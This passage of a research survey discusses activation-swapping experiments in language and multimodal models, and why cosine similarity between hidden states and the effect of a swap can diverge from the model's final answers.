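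The method also works on inputs that combine video and sound. *SyncRA* (2026) swapped two sections of a video but kept the audio unchanged, so a different scene appeared during a spoken cue. Copying only the states for the video section shown during the cue changed the answer in 83% of cases in one version of Qwen3-Omni and 93% in another. The copying covered nearly all the layers, so the result shows which section the answer depended on, but not the layer at which the model used it.

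### Swaps in the middle layers

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared similarity scores with swaps at different depths. They used pairs of sentences that shared a word with two meanings, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The distinguishing words have to come before the shared word. The paper also gives the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", but a decoder-only model has identical states at "bank" in both because the preceding words are the same.

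The researchers swapped the states of the shared word and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the other sentence. The cosines in the table come from a larger set of sentences, and the overlaps are for swaps in one direction:

| Model | Cosine, middle layers | Cosine, late layers | Overlap after early swap | Overlap after middle swap | Overlap after late swap |
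|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.79 | 0.83 | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.37 | 0.58 | 23% | 66% | 95% |

In the early layers, the state mostly represents the word itself, which both sentences share, so swapping it has little effect. Swapping it in the late layers changes the prediction almost automatically. Swaps in the middle layers are better evidence that the model uses the difference, because later layers could still attend to the original sentence and restore its meaning. In most of these swaps, the prediction still moved most of the way to the one for the other sentence.

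From the middle to the late layers, the two states became more similar while the predictions read from them moved further apart. Cosine similarity was therefore a poor measure of how much the change of meaning affected the prediction, although it still reflected the change. Late-layer cosines were 0.52 to 0.83, far from the value of 1 for identical states. In Llama, the late-layer cosine was 0.52 for a word with two meanings, compared with 0.81 for a word whose meaning stayed the same in a reordered sentence. These figures support a weaker claim than Scott and colleagues' conclusion that the distinction between meanings becomes increasingly invisible to similarity measures.

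### What a swap can leave undecided

The measured effect of a swap also depends on which output researchers examine. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) swapped whole states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B while the model was reasoning towards an answer. The swap made the model mention the intended alternative next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement state came from a random point in the same reasoning. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, against 0.3% with no swap. Researchers could have concluded that the model ignored the difference between the states if they had examined only the final answer, or that the state determined its decision if they had examined only the next mention.

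A successful swap can also mislead, because it combines a state from one prompt with the context of another, which the model may never encounter in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that the expected answer can depend on later computation that doesn't occur when the model produces the same answer naturally. Using prompts that differ in only one word reduces this risk, because the state and the context mostly match. Even then, a swap shows what a difference between states can do in the new context, and the model doesn't always use the difference that way in normal operation.

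### States that differ while the answer stays the same

Large differences can also have little effect. Venkatesh asked Llama-3.2-3B to count the same ten items using five different wordings. To see what the model was on course to answer, the study converted the state entering layer 26 directly into a prediction. Three of the wordings show how loosely this matched the final answer:

| Wording | Number read from the state entering layer 26 | Final answer |
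|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" version | 10 | 10 |
| "Tally" version | 8 | 10 |

The "how many" and "tally" versions produced the same correct answer, even though the numbers read from their states differed. The original and "how many" versions had states that gave the same number, but they produced different answers. Two states that give the same number can still differ in other ways that later layers use.

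Bell found a similar mismatch after small edits to prompts for GPT-2 Small. The study used a separate network to break the model's activity into features, each of which responds to a particular pattern. Changing "In the year 2025" to "In the year 2026" switched 3,743 features on or off, but changed the next-token prediction by only 0.033 nats. Capitalising the words in "The quick brown fox" switched fewer features, 3,155, but changed the prediction by 1.82 nats and changed which token was most likely.

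*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B on pictures altered in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Adding misleading text to a picture lowered the average cosine between the original and altered states to 0.866, but the model kept its answer in 81% of cases. Small shifts in a picture's position kept the cosine at about 0.99 but changed the answer in 6% of cases. These figures aren't perfectly matched, because the cosines came from open-ended prompts and the answers from multiple-choice ones, where the states moved less. The average cosines also include cases in which the answer changed.

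Wani and colleagues also track the margin between the model's top-ranked and second-ranked options. This margin can shrink even if the answer stays the same, so some apparently harmless movement in the hidden states could be a sign that the answer has become easier to change.

The distance between hidden states is still somewhat related to behaviour. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found that input edits that changed a model's answer moved its hidden states further, on average, than edits that didn't. This held at every layer, although the gap shrank in the last layers for image edits.

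Distance between hidden states can also follow meaning instead of wording. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared questions with paraphrases and with similarly worded questions about something else. The paraphrases had a lower average lexical similarity to the originals (0.51, compared with 0.61 for the other questions), but their hidden states were closer to those of the originals. This result is compatible with the failures of cosine similarity on negated sentences, because changing the subject of a question may move a hidden state further than adding "not" does.
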